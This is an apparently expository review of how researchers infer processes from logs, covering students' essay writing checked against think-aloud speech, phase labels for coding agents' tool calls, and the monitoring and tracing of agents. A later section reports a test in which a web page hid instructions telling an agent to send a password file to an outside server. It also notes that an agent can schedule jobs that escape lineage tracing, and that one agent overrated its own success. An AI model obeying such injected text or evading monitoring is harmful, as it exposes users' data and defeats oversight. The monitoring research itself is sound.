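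In the first comparison, the rules matched the students' speech poorly, with a median match rate of 38.97% in the training set. Median sensitivity was 21.60% and median "specificity" was 21.88%, both averaged over the seven processes for each student. Coverage was 97.43%, so the rules interpreted almost everything the students did, but the students' speech often contradicted those interpretations.

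Two confusions caused most of the mismatched time. The larger, between elaboration/organisation and first reading, accounted for 41.69%. The team had taken highlighting during reading as a sign that students were organising the material, but the students' speech suggested that they were mostly just reading and marking words to make them stand out. Confusion between monitoring and elaboration/organisation accounted for another 22.74%, mainly because a rule treated writing after a look at the instructions as monitoring, when the students were usually working out what to write.

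The researchers could use this comparison to find bad rules but not to find new ones. To find new ones, they ignored their process library and cut the sequence of actions wherever the speech code changed. They then grouped the pieces by speech code, such as monitoring or planning, and used process mining software to map the most frequent actions and transitions in each group. A pattern that was frequent in one group and rare in the others was a candidate for a new rule.

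Some candidates had much more evidence than others. Students returned from highlighting to a relevant page 146 times, and the speech code was first reading in 101 of these (69%). They went from highlighting to the essay's marking rubric only seven times, and the speech code was orientation in six of these (86%).

The researchers then combined these results with their theory into a final library of 31 rules and compared it with the speech again:

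| | Theory-driven library | Final library |
|---|---|---|
| Median match rate, 32 training students | 38.97% | 54.24% |
| Median match rate, 12 test students | 34.54% | 55.09% |

Sensitivity and "specificity" also rose in both groups, while coverage stayed above 90%. For a quarter of the training students, the match rate exceeded 65%. The reported significance levels come from the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for separate groups, but the before and after figures come from the same students. The gain among the 12 test students is still good evidence that the revised rules weren't just fitted to the training students. However, all 44 students did the same task in the same software, so the gain isn't evidence that the rules would work for other tasks.

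How good a 55% match rate is depends partly on what a trivial rule would achieve. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its figures allow a rough one. By the speech codes, first reading took up 22.37% of the session time, and all seven processes together took up 49.61%. A rule that labelled the whole session "first reading" would therefore match about 45% of the time that had a process code, or 38% if remarks coded "other" count as mismatches. That is about as good as the theory-driven library or better, and 10 to 17 points below the final library. The rule's average sensitivity would be only about 14%, because it would find one process out of seven. The match rate alone can look respectable mainly because two processes fill most of the time that has a process code.

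Fan and colleagues suggest that a match rate of 50% to 60% may already be ideal for this kind of log. They repeated the procedure and found it hard to improve the rate further. They also note that the log lacks detail that eye tracking could supply, such as whether a student who had paused in the essay window was looking at their notes. This is a reasonable explanation for why the rate was hard to improve, but a teacher who used the log to find out what one student was doing at one moment would still get an answer that, almost half the time, didn't match what the student said.

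### One action, many processes

The study's most useful results for reading a log are the tables that show which speech codes went with each pattern. They give estimates of P(process | action) for these students. Here are six of the patterns, in rounded percentages of the coded speech:

| Pattern | Elaboration/ organisation | First reading | Monitoring | Orientation | Planning | Re-reading or evaluation | Label in final library |
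|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions or rubric | 17 | 26 | 28 | 18 | 9 | 3 | Orientation |
| Instructions or rubric, then relevant page | 8 | 8 | 13 | 59 | 11 | 1 | Orientation |
| Instructions or rubric, then essay | 52 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 9 | 1 | Elaboration/organisation |
| Reading a relevant page | 16 | 66 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 | First reading |
| Checking the timer | 59 | 19 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Monitoring |
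| Labelling a highlight | 7 | 80 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Elaboration/organisation |

Reading the instructions or the rubric went with all seven codes, and none of them reached 30%. Entropy gives a single number for how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the i-th code. Entropy is zero if an action always goes with the same code, and log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, if all seven codes are equally likely. Entropy is about 2.4 bits for the instructions and rubric, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely processes, and about 1.6 bits for reading a relevant page, equivalent to a choice among three.

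Knowing which page a student came from makes the process behind an action much easier to infer. When students went from the instructions to a relevant page, orientation accounted for 59% of the coded speech, and entropy fell to about 1.8 bits. When they went from the instructions to the essay, the most likely process was elaboration/organisation.

Orientation made up only about 5% of the process-coded speech overall but 18% while students read the instructions, almost a fourfold increase. Reading the instructions is therefore fairly strong evidence for orientation, even though on any given occasion the student was probably doing something else. In the final library, each action has a single label, and the label for reading the instructions is orientation.

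The final library splits two planner patterns at 15 minutes, but the evidence for the split is weaker for one than for the other. When students opened the planner on its own, their speech was coded as planning 45% of the time in the first 15 minutes and never after that, when 50% was coded as monitoring. This fits the split. When students moved between the instructions and the planner, their speech in the first 15 minutes was 62% orientation and only 20% planning, and the table has no coded speech for the rest of the session.

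### When theory overruled the speech

Almost 80% of timer checks coincided with speech coded as elaboration/organisation or first reading, and only 13% with speech coded as monitoring. Fan and colleagues still labelled timer checks as monitoring and accepted a lower match rate. They argue that students who glance at the timer while writing are keeping track of the time but rarely say so, because they go on talking about the essay, and the coders label only what they hear.

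This is probably right. It's hard to think of a reason to open a countdown timer other than to see how much time is left, and the click takes only a moment. Monitoring made up about 11% of the process-coded speech over the whole session and 13% around timer checks, a difference so small that it suggests the speech offers little evidence either way. If timer checks were a form of elaboration, we would still need to explain how looking at a clock contributes to it.

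The researchers trusted students' speech over theory when interpreting highlighting, but kept to theory when interpreting timer checks. If researchers can set speech aside whenever it conflicts with a rule they believe in, the comparison can no longer refute that rule. The timer decision is defensible because checking a timer is brief and takes little thought, which gives a specific reason to expect students not to mention it. Researchers could test that reason by asking students about their timer checks straight after the session.

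The team kept the labels of other rules with less justification. Labelling a highlight counts as elaboration/organisation in the final library, although 80% of the accompanying speech was first reading. Opening a relevant page a second time counts as re-reading, but coders classed the accompanying speech as re-reading only 4% of the time and as first reading 51% of the time. Here the log may well be more accurate, because the server records whether a student has opened a page before, which a coder listening to someone read aloud may not know. The log has no such obvious advantage for highlight labels. The article defends the timer decision in detail but covers the others with a general statement that the team weighed speech against theory.

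Fan and colleagues call what the students said while thinking aloud a "reference point" and stress that it isn't absolute truth. The match rate therefore measures agreement between two imperfect instruments. A mismatch means either that at least one of them is wrong about the process or that the student was doing two things at once, and deciding which takes further argument.

### How far to trust what people say

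The case for using speech goes back to Ericsson and Simon, who proposed that people thinking aloud voice what they are currently attending to. They argued that this changes a person's thinking only if the instructions demand information the person would not otherwise attend to. Asking students to say whatever is on their minds should therefore be fairly safe, but asking them to explain each click would not be, because they would have to come up with reasons they might never have considered. The account also predicts gaps in the speech, since a habitual action that needs hardly any attention may leave nothing to report. This seems to have happened with the timer.

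Fan and colleagues discuss three objections to thinking aloud. It may interfere with the work, since students have to learn and talk at the same time (*reactivity*). Some people are bad at putting their thinking into words (*verbal acuity*). And even a fluent remark may be a poor guide to the process behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a student goes back to the instructions to judge whether the current reading is relevant, which is a form of evaluation. If the student can't explain this, the coders may hear only someone re-reading the instructions.

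The researchers' replies are mostly practical. They trained the students and the coders, prompted students who fell silent, used an established coding scheme and used theory to correct the speech where it seemed incomplete. They also cite earlier research in which think-aloud data predicted learning achievement better than questionnaires did. That is a good reason to prefer speech to questionnaires, but it doesn't show that speech is accurate enough to correct a log.

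None of these measures deals with reactivity, the possibility that thinking aloud changes how students work. All 44 students thought aloud, so there was no silent group to compare their logs with. Fan and colleagues recommend calibrating the rules on a small group that thinks aloud and then using them on many students who don't. If talking makes students slower or more deliberate, the rules will be tuned to behaviour that silent students don't share.

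The silences are a related problem, because the coded time is a fair sample of the session only if students stop talking at random. If they go quiet when the work gets difficult, the rules have been checked least where a teacher would most want to rely on them. Prompting students to keep talking fills some of the gaps, but it also interrupts them.

Cheng and colleagues go further and describe think-aloud protocols as unsuitable for revealing actual learning processes, partly because talking can trigger processes that would not otherwise occur. They prefer logs, yet they call their process library validated by citing its comparison with thinking aloud. If their objection is as strong as they suggest, it weakens their library too.

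### Later tests of the method

In a later study, *Towards a fuller picture*, Fan, Rakovic and colleagues (2023) again recorded 44 university students and divided the sessions into time segments. Log and speech indicated the same process in 17.18% of the segments and different processes in 27.17%. In about 45%, only one of the two indicated any process. The researchers conclude that the two sources complement each other and can rarely replace each other. The 17.18% counts segments regardless of length, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of time, but it is a reason for caution about a match rate of 55%.

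Yu, Halpin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Predictive Learning Sequences in a College Math Course*, tried a different approach with 49 students who worked through a lesson on ellipses. They first selected six logged events, or sequences of up to three events, that predicted quiz scores. They then checked whether students talked differently during these sequences than in the session as a whole. If students didn't, their speech gives no reason to link the sequence to any particular process.

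The paper reports a clear difference for only one of the six sequences, in which students opened the second homework question and checked their answer. Of the 66 coded remarks they made at the time, 40 (61%) were about mathematical strategies, compared with 28% over the whole session. Four other sequences showed no significant difference, and one had too few remarks to test.

The published counts suggest a better result than this. The paper's test statistic for the homework sequence is 37.63, and recalculating it from the paper's table gives the same value. The same calculation gives about 38 for rewinding a video, where 31 of 50 remarks were about general learning strategies such as rereading, and about 32 for finishing the second homework question and then opening and checking the third. Both values would be highly significant, but the paper reports a p-value of 1 for each, so those two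 null results look like errors. However, the test treats every remark as independent, which overstates the evidence when one student rewinds six times in five minutes. The other two sequences without a reported difference had only 11 and 12 remarks, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Yu and colleagues also summarize an earlier study from their group, which matched each logged event with speech up to ten seconds before or after it. More than 80% of the events had speech within that window, and 10 of 14 event types had a most common speech code. In later data from real classrooms, those ten event types predicted students' exam and course results. This is encouraging because it tests the labels against something other than speech. However, the most common code for an event type may still apply to only a minority of cases, as it did for students reading the instructions in the Dutch study.

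Speech can also confirm a log label but change how we should interpret it. In research on tutoring software, "gaming the system" means getting through exercises by guessing rapidly or exploiting hints, and researchers usually treat it as a sign of disengagement. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recorded ten students solving chemistry problems. They divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming. In those clips, the students often spoke at greater length and were more likely to be processing information or noticing errors, but less likely to be planning. The logs correctly showed guessing and hint use, but it would have been wrong to infer that these ten students had stopped thinking.

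### Using the rules elsewhere

Fan and colleagues advise researchers to retest the rules whenever the task or the software changes. Several later projects have instead relied on the original validation. Cheng and colleagues applied a version with 32 patterns to 66 pupils at Australian secondary schools and 59 students at a Chinese university, who wrote in English as a second language. They say the coding is guaranteed to be reliable because a program matches fixed patterns. This ensures that the same actions always get the same label, but not that the label is correct. Some rules also need reinterpreting. The university students had two hours, so the first 15 minutes were no longer the first third of the session, and the planner rule could refer to either.

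Fernández-Nieto, Garcés and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regulated Learning in Essay Writing*, used a library of 32 sequences with pupils aged 12 to 15 in Colombia, who wrote essays in Spanish. They too cite earlier studies for the library's validity, and they still count a timer check as monitoring. They found little monitoring and concluded that secondary students lack strategies for planning, monitoring and evaluating their writing on their own. They may be right, but the Dutch students' speech showed that monitoring often accompanies actions with other labels, such as reading the instructions. Nobody has checked which actions accompany monitoring in 13-year-olds, so the low count could reflect either how little the pupils monitored or how the rules label their actions.

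These errors matter more when software acts on the labels. *The FLoRA Engine* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs such a parser while students work and uses the results to choose prompts for them. The paper gives highlighting as an example of an action that may indicate organizing, but the Dutch students' speech did not support that interpretation. If a live system used that rule, it would label a student who was only marking words while reading as organizing the material, and the student might not get a prompt to start organizing.

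## Coding agents: turning tool calls into phases of work

Programmers conventionally repair software by finding the fault, changing the code, and then checking the change. Researchers who study coding agents use this order to group logged tool calls into phases of work. In effect, they write an action library and a process library, as Fan and colleagues did for students. But they have no speech to compare their phase labels with, so they base most of them on rules about tools and the order of events.

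### From tool calls to a graph and a string

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied such rules to 4,000 runs of two repair agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The study ran each agent with four language models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and Claude Sonnet 4) on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. All four models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results describe older agents.

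A program converts each log into a graph called a *Graphectory*. It first splits commands that bundle several operations, then creates one node for each distinct action, meaning a type of action with particular arguments. If the agent repeats an action exactly, the program draws another arrow to the existing node, so repetition appears as a loop. These arrows, called temporal edges, follow the order of events. Structural edges connect a folder to its files and a file to the blocks of code in it. A temporal edge that runs in the opposite direction to a structural edge shows that the agent went into a folder and came back out.

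The program assigns each node to localization (L, finding the fault), patching (P), or validation (V, checking the repair). Actions that fit none of these, such as submitting the patch, count as general. A *Langutory* is the resulting sequence written as a string of letters, with a number for consecutive actions in the same phase.

For the bug django-10973, SWE-agent with Devstral produced L₅P₅LPV. The agent spent five steps finding the fault and writing a test to reproduce it, then attempted five edits, but the last two failed. It looked at the file again, made one more edit and ran its test. With DeepSeek-V3, the same agent produced L₆P. Both runs fixed the bug. Without the subscripts, the strings are LPLPV and LP, which are short enough to compare across thousands of runs.

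DeepSeek-V3 ran no tests in this run, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the run contained no validation. But the log shows that the model considered edge cases in text before submitting. The string omits this step because the rules count only tool use as validation.

### How an action gets its phase

Some tools belong to a single phase. For the others, the rules ask whether the action involves a test file and whether any earlier action has patched the code:

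| Action | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Run Python or the test program | L | V |
| Create or edit a test file | L | V |
| Create or edit another file | P | P |
| Read or search test files | L | V |
| Read or search other files | L | L |

Running the tests before an edit therefore counts as reproducing the fault, and running them afterwards counts as validating the repair. Using context this way is sensible, but the rules treat a probable interpretation as certain. In the invented example of Bayes' rule earlier, a test run after an edit was a check about 86% of the time. These rules always count it as one, even if the agent has moved on to a second fault and is running the tests to find it.

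The last row of the table has the opposite problem. When an agent rereads its own edit to check it, the rules label the step "localization" (L). In one run on the bug sympy-19783, SWE-agent edited a file, reviewed the code for further bugs, and then reran its reproduction script. The review could have been a search for a new fault or a check of the edit, and the rules label it L either way.

One mistake can also affect later labels. Agents often write a short script to reproduce a bug. If the program doesn't recognize the script as a test file, it labels creating the script as patching and, as a result, labels running it as validation. The agent would then appear to have started with a repair, when it was only reproducing the bug.

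Merging repeated actions causes a further difficulty, because the same command can be localization the first time and validation the second. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows such a case in a tool for browsing the graphs. An agent ran one script before and after its patch, so the single node for that command has two colours, one for each phase. Assigning the node only one phase would have hidden this ambiguity.

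### What the strings show about agents

Most runs start with localization, and the average run passes through about eight phases, though one had 188. With the same model, OpenHands usually stays in localization longer than SWE-agent, which soon begins alternating between patching and validation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands' more detailed instructions. Both agents' instructions are to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, edit and test. A run that goes from localization to patching to validation is therefore good evidence that the model followed its instructions, but weak evidence that it made its own plan.

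The pattern also varies with the model. On resolved problems of medium difficulty, the most common pattern for SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 was LPV (localization, patching, validation). With Claude Sonnet 4 it was L₆PVLV, which has more localization before the patch and a second round of localization and validation afterwards. On hard problems that SWE-agent with Devstral failed to resolve, the pattern was three localization steps followed by patching and validation four times in a row.

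Resolved runs almost always ended in validation, while unresolved ones often ended in localization or patching. SWE-agent stops when a run has cost $2 and OpenHands stops after 100 iterations, so a failing agent may reach the limit in the middle of an edit. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a final test run causes success.

The researchers also looked for wasteful behaviour. They defined nine patterns, such as viewing overlapping parts of a file or retrying a failed edit, and found one run with 183 attempts at the same kind of replacement. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved more problems than the other models but showed more of the wasteful localization patterns. The researchers suggest that its longer exploration helps on difficult problems and is wasted on others. Some of the repeated reading may also have been useful, in which case it would be wrong to call the pattern inefficient.

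### Interrupting agents when the phases look wrong

A program can build the graph while an agent works, so Liu and colleagues tested whether warnings based on the graph would help. Their monitor checked SWE-agent's actions for three problems: skipped or reordered phases, repeated cycles of actions, and long stretches in one phase. When it detected either of the first two, it deleted the latest step and sent the model a message describing the problem, such as skipped validation. When it detected a long stretch, it kept the step and added advice.

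They tried this on 86 problems where the trouble had recurred in at least two of three repeated runs:

| Model | Problems | Resolved without monitor | Resolved with monitor | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The percentages correspond to roughly 9 resolved problems without the monitor and 19 with it. But the researchers counted a problem as resolved without the monitor only if every run with the recurring trouble (two or three per problem) resolved it, and they describe no such requirement for the monitored agent. An agent with a 30% chance of fixing a bug on each independent attempt would succeed on both of two attempts only 9% of the time. The different counting rules could therefore produce an improvement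 of this size even if the monitor did not help the agent resolve problems.

The shorter runs are more convincing, especially for Devstral. Cycles also became rare. All of the selected problems had them before the monitor was added, and fewer than 10% had them with it. But the monitor deletes the step that completes a cycle, so part of that fall may be automatic if the researchers measured cycles in the log after deletion. The fall in skipped phases has a similar explanation. The model can't submit until it has run a test, so the log will contain a V whether or not the test could have revealed a bad repair.

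### A finer set of categories

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied fewer runs more closely. They sampled 40 runs from each of three agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, and divided them into 2,822 iterations. Each iteration consists of a *thought* (the text the model writes before acting), an action and a result.

Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions into eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. "Reproduce" means writing a test that confirms the bug, while executing a test counts as "run tests" whether it happens before or after a fix. A test run before an edit therefore counts as localization in Liu and colleagues' scheme but as testing in this one. Both definitions are valid, but a reader can't compare the share of testing in the two studies without relabelling one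 of them.

Fixing accounted for 23% of all actions, and testing and explaining for 20% each. In OpenHands, exploring and searching made up half of the actions in the first fifth of a run, while fixing, reproducing and testing made up 75% of those in the last fifth. The researchers then counted sequences of four consecutive actions. The common sequences in successful runs mixed exploration, explanation and fixes, along with testing for agents that ran tests. Failed runs had more repetition, such as four fixes in a row.

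Failed runs of RepairAgent were also longer, averaging 40 iterations compared with 22 for successful ones. The agent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40, so the length is mostly a consequence of failure, and some of the repetition probably is too.

Bouzenia and Pradel also judged how the parts of the triples related to one another, over about 14,000 pairs. They counted an action as misaligned if it didn't follow from the thought before it. Misaligned actions were rare, at 1.4% of pairs for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover, but they could waste many iterations. On one bug, RepairAgent found a plausible fix, set out to refine it and then submitted an empty one. The run continued to iteration 38, although the correct patch had been available at iteration 6.

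The researchers note that 12 of 30 failed RepairAgent runs contained a misalignment, compared with one of ten successful runs. These proportions depend partly on run length, since a run of 40 iterations has more chances to contain a misalignment than a run of 22. The rates per pair were 1.4% in failed runs and 0.8% in successful ones, which would produce roughly the observed proportions over runs of those lengths. "Alignment" in this study means only that the action fits the text, which doesn't establish that the text led the model to act.

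### Definitions and checks

The phases in a Graphectory are defined for kinds of action, such as "run pytest", rather than judged for each occurrence in the logs. Two of the researchers and the model GPT-5 independently assigned phases to each kind of action, using tool documentation and general knowledge of software repair, and the two researchers settled disagreements. The article does not report how often the three agreed. The label "V" thus means "a test command after a patch", and by that definition it can hardly be wrong. Reading it as "the agent checked its repair" is a further claim, which nobody compared with another source.

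The Dutch study's first process library was also untested until the researchers compared it with the students' speech, which it matched less than 40% of the time. Phase labels for coding agents may well do better, because the purpose of a test program is clearer than the purpose of rereading a page, but their accuracy has not been measured.

Bouzenia and Pradel drew somewhat more on the logs when assigning categories. They mapped known tools to categories automatically, but one researcher read the remaining actions, such as general terminal commands, and discussed doubtful ones with others. They excluded the 8.3% of actions that fitted no category. They mention checking agreement between annotators but report no result. Even high agreement would only have shown that the researchers applied their own categories consistently.

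Whether a run resolved its problem is independent evidence because it comes from the benchmark's tests, not the phase labels. It helps show that the patterns matter, but a label can predict success without naming the right process. Liu and colleagues made one useful manual check, reading a sample of 15% of the graphs to see whether the stretches their rules flagged as inefficient really were. They rejected every flag in the validation phase, where the rules had mistaken repeated testing for wasted effort.

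Some labels would be easy to test further. For a test run labelled V, a researcher could check whether the tests execute the lines the agent changed, and whether they fail on the old code. If neither is true, the run could not have validated the repair. These checks need only the code and the tests, so they don't depend on what the model wrote about its work.

### How many steps are in ten calls?

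All of these counts depend on what the analyst treats as one action. In an invented run of ten tool calls, an agent first makes six calls that each read a different file. The next three each edit a file and run the tests in a single shell command, and the last runs the same tests again. The share of this run that counts as testing depends on whether the analyst treats each combined edit and test as one action or two.

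| Unit of counting | Reads | Edits | Tests | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per call, from its first operation | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10% |
| One label per operation | 6 | 3 | 4 | 31% |
| One node per distinct action | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10% |
| One unit per unbroken phase | 1 | 3 | 3 | 43% |

The first method counts only the edit in each combined command, so it misses three of the four test runs. Its string would be L₆P₃V, which makes it look as if the agent made three fixes before testing any of them. Bouzenia and Pradel list this behaviour as a debugging fault. Splitting the combined commands in the same log gives L₆PVPVPV₂, which shows that the agent tested every edit.

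Counting nodes also gives 10%, but for a different reason. The program found all four test runs but merged them because their commands are identical, so the repetition shows up in the arrows, not the node count. Counting unbroken phases treats the six reads as one step, which is reasonable if the agent was following one function through several files, but less so if each read tested a different idea about the fault.

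None of these units suits every purpose. Checking whether the agent tested each edit requires the operations in order. Time or tokens are probably better for measuring where the agent spent its effort, since one test run can take longer than six reads. The choice of unit matters most when comparing agents. OpenHands often chains shell commands within a step, so counting calls would understate its activity compared with an agent that issues the same commands separately.

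Jyu and colleagues' program splits commands by parsing them according to the grammar of Bash, a common command shell, and records each chained operation separately. This recovers what the agent requested, which may differ from what happened. In Bash, the operator "&&" runs the second command only if the first succeeds, so if an edit fails, the tests chained after it never run. A program that only splits the text would still count those tests, though the result of the call usually shows whether they ran. Splitting also fails when the agent writes a script that searches, edits and tests, because the log then contains one command that runs the script.

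Over the 3,973 runs that weren't empty, the raw logs average 35,664 lines and the graphs about 35 nodes. In a small trial, five people searched logs for things such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 84% of the tasks right with the graphs and 8% with a plain text viewer. But they always used the text viewer first, and the tasks suited a visual display. No task tested whether a phase label was right.

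### Event abstraction in process mining

This problem is an old one in process mining, a set of methods for reconstructing workflows from event data. The input is an event log in which every event has at least a case (the run it belongs to), an activity name and a timestamp. Computer systems usually record events in more detail than an analyst needs, and *event abstraction* converts these events into larger activities.

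The mapping from tool calls to phases is many-to-many, as with the reads and combined commands above. To handle this, analysts can use a *context window* and label each event based on the events around it. The Graphectory rules use a one-sided window, the whole run up to that point, so they can label events while the agent works. With a window that also included later events, analysts could label rereading a file as localization if another edit follows and as checking if the agent then submits its patch. Analysts can also *segment* the log first, for example at every edit, and label each segment as a whole.

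In supervised abstraction, a second source supplies the correct activity for some events, and an analyst or a program learns which patterns go with each activity. Fan and colleagues did this when they cut the students' logs wherever the speech code changed. Unsupervised methods group recurring sequences, which an analyst then names. Bouzenia and Pradel's four-action sequences come close to this, although people had already named the individual actions.

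Much process mining of AI agents avoids the problem by using tool names as activities. *COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth) studies an agent that answers questions about semiconductor suppliers by writing database queries. Its three tools are search, describe and query. The agent answered 69 questions ten times each, and the paper compares the runs it rated as successes with those it rated as failures. The agent went straight from search results to a query 14% of the time in failures and 9% in successes. New instructions restricting this shortcut reduced its overall rate from 10% to 5%.

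The split relied on the agent's own rating, which was too generous. The agent reported success in 69% of runs, but its average F1 score was at most 0.66 for any class of question, so some reported successes must have been at least partly wrong. F1 is an outside measure that combines the share of returned results that are right with the share of right results that the query returned. In a second round, Dorsch and colleagues added F1 to the comparison. Instructions based on the two rounds raised the average score for the three simpler classes of question, but lowered it for the most complex class, from 0.20 to 0.16 and 0.15.

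Fournier, Limonad and David, in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, used process mining to study how much an agent system's behavior varies when the input stays the same. They ran a three-agent system 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic to a calculator agent, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. Removing the tools from the manager's definition didn't fully stop this, but stricter instructions did.

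The researchers call a branch in the workflow a *decision point* if the developer's instructions call for it and a *variation point* if it arises from the model's randomness. To tell which, they had Llama 3.3 70B, the language model the three agents also used, compare the branch with the instructions. For a branch after division, it found an instruction to do addition next, so the method classified the branch as a decision point. But the instruction didn't explain the variation that mattered, which was that sometimes the calculator and sometimes the manager did the addition.

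Only 122 of the runs reached this branch. To estimate the share p that takes one path to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, one needs about this many observations:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For this branch, a margin of five percentage points requires 157 observations. Finding rare paths takes more, and a 95% chance of seeing a path that occurs 1% of the time requires more than 298. So even if 100 logs are identical, there is still a fair chance that they missed an exception.

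The choice of case matters as much as the choice of activity. In the final paper, each run is a case and each activity combines an agent with a tool. In an earlier version, Fournier and colleagues described each agent as a case and each tool as an activity. Taken literally, the earlier description would put the manager's addition and the calculator's division in different cases, so the analysis would not show the handover between them. Both versions report the same results for the branch, which suggests that they corrected the description and not the analysis.

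The order of calls can also mislead, because adjacent calls may be unrelated. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to recover which earlier output each call used in *AGENTTRAILS*. Their program draws an exact link when a later call contains a file path or identifier that an earlier call returned, and a candidate link when the two only share values or terms. A language model then proposes changes to the graph. The graph keeps exact, candidate and model-proposed links distinct, so a reader can discount the weaker ones. The system can also align similar calls from several runs to show detours that only one run took.

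Such links could help with segmentation, since six reads that all feed into one edit are more likely to be one step than six reads that feed into nothing. But even an exact link can be false, for example if the agent got the path from the user's request rather than from the search that also returned it. Wu and colleagues have annotated 10 logs by hand with 234 correct links to test their system. They call the early results promising but haven't published accuracy figures.

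### Below the tool call

When a single call runs a script, the operating system has a more detailed record of what followed than the agent's own log does. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that one instruction can set off many operations that the agent's log doesn't contain. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects these operations and connects them to the model's output. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the model's messages where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them, and records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make.

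AgentSight links the two streams in three ways. *Process lineage* traces each program back through the chain of programs that started it to the agent. *Temporal proximity* associates a model response with events in the next 100 to 500 milliseconds. *Argument matching* searches the system events for file names, web addresses or commands from the response. A second language model then reads the combined trace and explains what it finds suspicious.

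In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions to send a password file to an outside server, disguised as a step in building a program. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from the first web request to the transfer of the file, and the second model identified the attack. For questions about effects, this record is much more useful than a log line showing that a build command succeeded. It would also show whether a script that was supposed to run tests ever started the test program.

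Each kind of link can fail, however:

- Lineage establishes that an event came from the agent's programs, but not which response led to it. It can also lose the trail: according to *AgentLoupe* (2026), an agent can schedule a job that a system service runs long after the agent has exited.
- A time window can miss an operation that starts a few seconds into a script. If two agents work in parallel, it can also assign one agent's file access to the other's response.
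- Argument matching misses a file name that a script computes while running, and can find false matches for a common name such as "config".

Using the three together should reduce these errors, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the links are right. They measured the delay, which averaged 2.9% over three tasks, and described three case studies. One case study followed six agents working on the same code, where wrong assignments would be most likely. It produced 3,153 merged events but had no reference to compare them with.

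The paper's claim that the signals "definitively establish causal relationships" is therefore too strong. The paper also calls the model's messages the "intent stream", although they contain only what the model received and wrote. *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious about its own system, which records explicit links between a model call and the operations that followed. It does not claim that the meaning of one event caused another.

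More detailed logs still need abstraction. A single test run may open hundreds of files, and a program that labelled every opened file as "reading" would wrongly report that the agent was exploring the code, when the agent had issued only one command. An analyst can confirm from the kernel's record that the tests ran, but still has to group those hundreds of events into one test run and decide whether that run was a check.

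## Human-labelled traces: checking a log reader and correcting its counts

To find out how often a rule mislabels an agent's steps, someone has to label the same logs independently. Several teams have labelled agent traces by hand, mostly to record what went wrong in failed runs, and then tested whether language models assign the same labels. A model used this way and a fixed rule such as "a test run after an edit is validation" are both log readers, and the same methods can measure their errors.

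Three collections of human-labelled traces date from 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues) marked errors in the individual operations of a run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) introduced Who&When, which names the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

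| | MAST | TRAIL | Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the labels describe | Which failure modes occur in a trace | Type, place and impact of each error | One responsible agent and one decisive step |
| Size | 1,642 traces, most labelled by a model | 148 traces with 841 errors | 184 failed runs from 127 systems |
| Human annotators | Six experts | Four people experienced in software and log debugging | Three experts on AI agents |
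| Evidence of agreement | Kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces | Reviewers changed about 5% of operations | Consensus, after doubts about 15% to 30% of labels |
| Best model result in the original paper | Kappa of 0.77 with the experts | 11% for type and place together | 53.5% for the agent, 14.2% for the step |

### How far the annotators agreed

MAST's failure modes include repeating a step and ignoring another agent's input. The annotators reached their kappa of 0.88 after three rounds of discussion, so it measures agreement among people who had worked out the definitions together. Human agreement was 0.79 on systems not used to develop the list, and this figure is a better guide to how the definitions work on new material.

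OpenAI's o1 model supplied most of the labels in the full collection. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77 when its prompt included labelled examples and 0.58 when it didn't. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to other agents, gives the accuracy of MAST's model annotator as 94%. High accuracy is easy to reach here because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If o1 and the experts marked modes equally often, an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 together imply that a mode was present in about 15% of the judgements. A labeller that always answered "absent" would then be right about 85% of the time, and roughly one in five of the failures that o1 reported would be false.

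The TRAIL annotators went through each trace one operation, or span, at a time. A trace took them 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking added about 80 more. Deshpande and colleagues report no kappa. As evidence of agreement, they report that reviewers changed 5.63% of spans in one group of traces and 5.31% in another. But reviewers who see existing labels will probably accept some they would not have chosen themselves, and most spans contain no error to disagree about. The annotators found errors in 575 of 1,987 spans, or 29%. If the same share of the reviewed spans had errors, and reviewers changed only those spans, they changed nearly one in five of them.

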